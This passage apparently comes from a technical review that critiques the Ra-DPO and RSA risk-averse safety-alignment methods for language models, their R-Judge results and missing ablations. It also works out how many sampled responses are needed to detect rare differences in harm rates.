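The base model, Ra-DPO and SACPO all have lower F1 scores than the program that flags everything. RSA beats that program by less than four points. The last column is more informative because flagging everything or nothing scores 50 there. Ra-DPO and SACPO score barely above 50, while RSA with CVaR scores 65.

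RSA with CVaR finds about as many unsafe records as SACPO, and its specificity, the share of safe records it labels safe, is 26 percentage points higher. That difference is nearly six standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of records. SACPO also gave 17 unusable answers, but counting all of them as correct verdicts on safe records would raise its specificity only to 31%. A second training run of each method would still be needed to show that the methods caused the difference.

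This is the strongest result in either paper, but it concerns whether a model recognises harm. A model may flag mixing bleach and ammonia as dangerous in someone else's conversation and still recommend it in its own.

### Did the risk measure make the difference?

RSA differs from SACPO in more than its risk measure. SACPO applies plain DPO twice, without a sequential term. RSA adds such a term *and* uses a risk measure in it. The methods form a grid:

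| | No sequential term | Sequential term with the mean | Sequential term with CVaR or entropic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of training | DPO | TDPO | Ra-DPO |
| Helpfulness, then safety | SACPO | not tested | RSA |

The experiments lack an important comparison, two rounds of TDPO₂, which would have everything that RSA has except risk aversion. Without it, it is impossible to tell whether RSA's lead over SACPO comes from the nested risk measure or from the sequential term, which would also limit drift under the plain mean. RSA's lead over Ra-DPO, about 8.5 points of F1 with CVaR, includes the effect of the second round and its harmlessness labels.

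The form of the second loss seems to matter even without risk measures. Wachi and colleagues found that training for helpfulness with DPO and then for safety with KTO gave significantly worse models than using DPO for both. Using KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety worked well.

In the Ra-DPO experiments, the TDPO and Ra-DPO runs differ only in Φ, since they share the data, the procedure and the value of α. But those runs measured only drift, ranking and general answer quality. The RSA experiments measured harm, but their only comparison that changes Φ alone is between CVaR and the entropic measure. On R-Judge, these two have almost the same F1, with higher recall for the entropic measure and higher specificity for CVaR. Zhang and colleagues call CVaR the more conservative of the two and say that the entropic measure optimises average performance. The second description is odd because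 the entropic measure is also risk-averse, and can be extremely so at the values of μ in the Ra-DPO paper.

The paper shows the effect of varying the strength of risk aversion only in plots of the models' outputs for helpful and unsafe prompts. The plots use t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data on a flat map. Zhang and colleagues take a clear gap between the two groups as a sign that the model has learned to separate safe from harmful content. But the two kinds of prompt cover different topics, so the outputs would also form separate groups if the model gave harmful answers to all the unsafe prompts. The plots therefore cannot show whether a stricter q or a larger μ lowers the harm rate.

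As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of Ra-DPO or RSA. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), a later paper on a similar idea, scores individual tokens for risk and uses the scores in DPO training, but it compares its method only with DPO, SimPO, TIS-DPO, T-REG and SePO. The last three also work with individual tokens, but none of the five uses a nested risk measure.

### The missing experiment

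A decisive test would start every version of the safety step from the same model trained for helpfulness, with the same harmlessness labels and the same loss. Only Φ would vary, among the mean, upper-tail CVaR at two or three values of q, and the entropic measure. Setting α to zero would add plain DPO, and with it SACPO, as another baseline.

Each version needs to be tested at several settings of β and α to compare harm rates between equally helpful models. Otherwise, a stricter Φ might reduce harm only because it restrains the model more or puts more weight on cost, which a developer could do without a risk measure. The test should also allow for the possibility that CVaR raises the harm rate, because at strict settings the risk term weakens the push against a bad token once that token fills the tail.

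The prompts should include ordinary requests as well as hostile ones, because the risk measure is supposed to help with rare failures. Suppose that the model trained with the mean has a harm rate of 1% and the one trained with CVaR has 0.5%. The usual formula for the number of responses needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005,

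n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 = about 4,670.

The 83 hostile prompts in the RSA evaluation would be enough to distinguish a harm rate of 40% from one of 20%, which takes 79 responses per model, but they are too few to assess rare harms. At one response per prompt, a model with a harm rate of 1% has a 43% chance of producing no harmful responses, and a model with a rate of 0.5% has a 66% chance. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% takes about 47,000 responses per model, with about 47 harmful responses expected from the first model and 23 from the second.

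The figure of 4,670 assumes independent responses, a perfect judge and no variation between training runs. The table shows the effect of relaxing these assumptions one at a time, using made-up but plausible values.

| Situation | Responses per method |
|---|---|
| Independent responses, perfect judge | 4,670 |
| Ten responses to each prompt, with a correlation of 0.2 between them | 13,080 |
| Judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones | 12,990 |
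| Same judge, but people check every flagged response | 5,190 |
| Five training runs per method, whose harm rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 points | 9,380 |

Asking many different questions is therefore much better than repeating a few. At a harm rate of 0.5%, more than two thirds of the responses this judge flags would be harmless. People could remove these false alarms by hand, though, because with about 5,190 responses per model they would have to read fewer than 200 flagged ones in all.

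Variation between training runs is harder to measure because a single run can't reveal it, however many responses are sampled. With five runs per method, the requirement in the last row is about 1,900 responses from each trained model. With three, it rises to nearly 29,000. The five-run requirement is modest compared with training, which processes 162,000 responses in the safety step alone, over three passes through 27,000 pairs.
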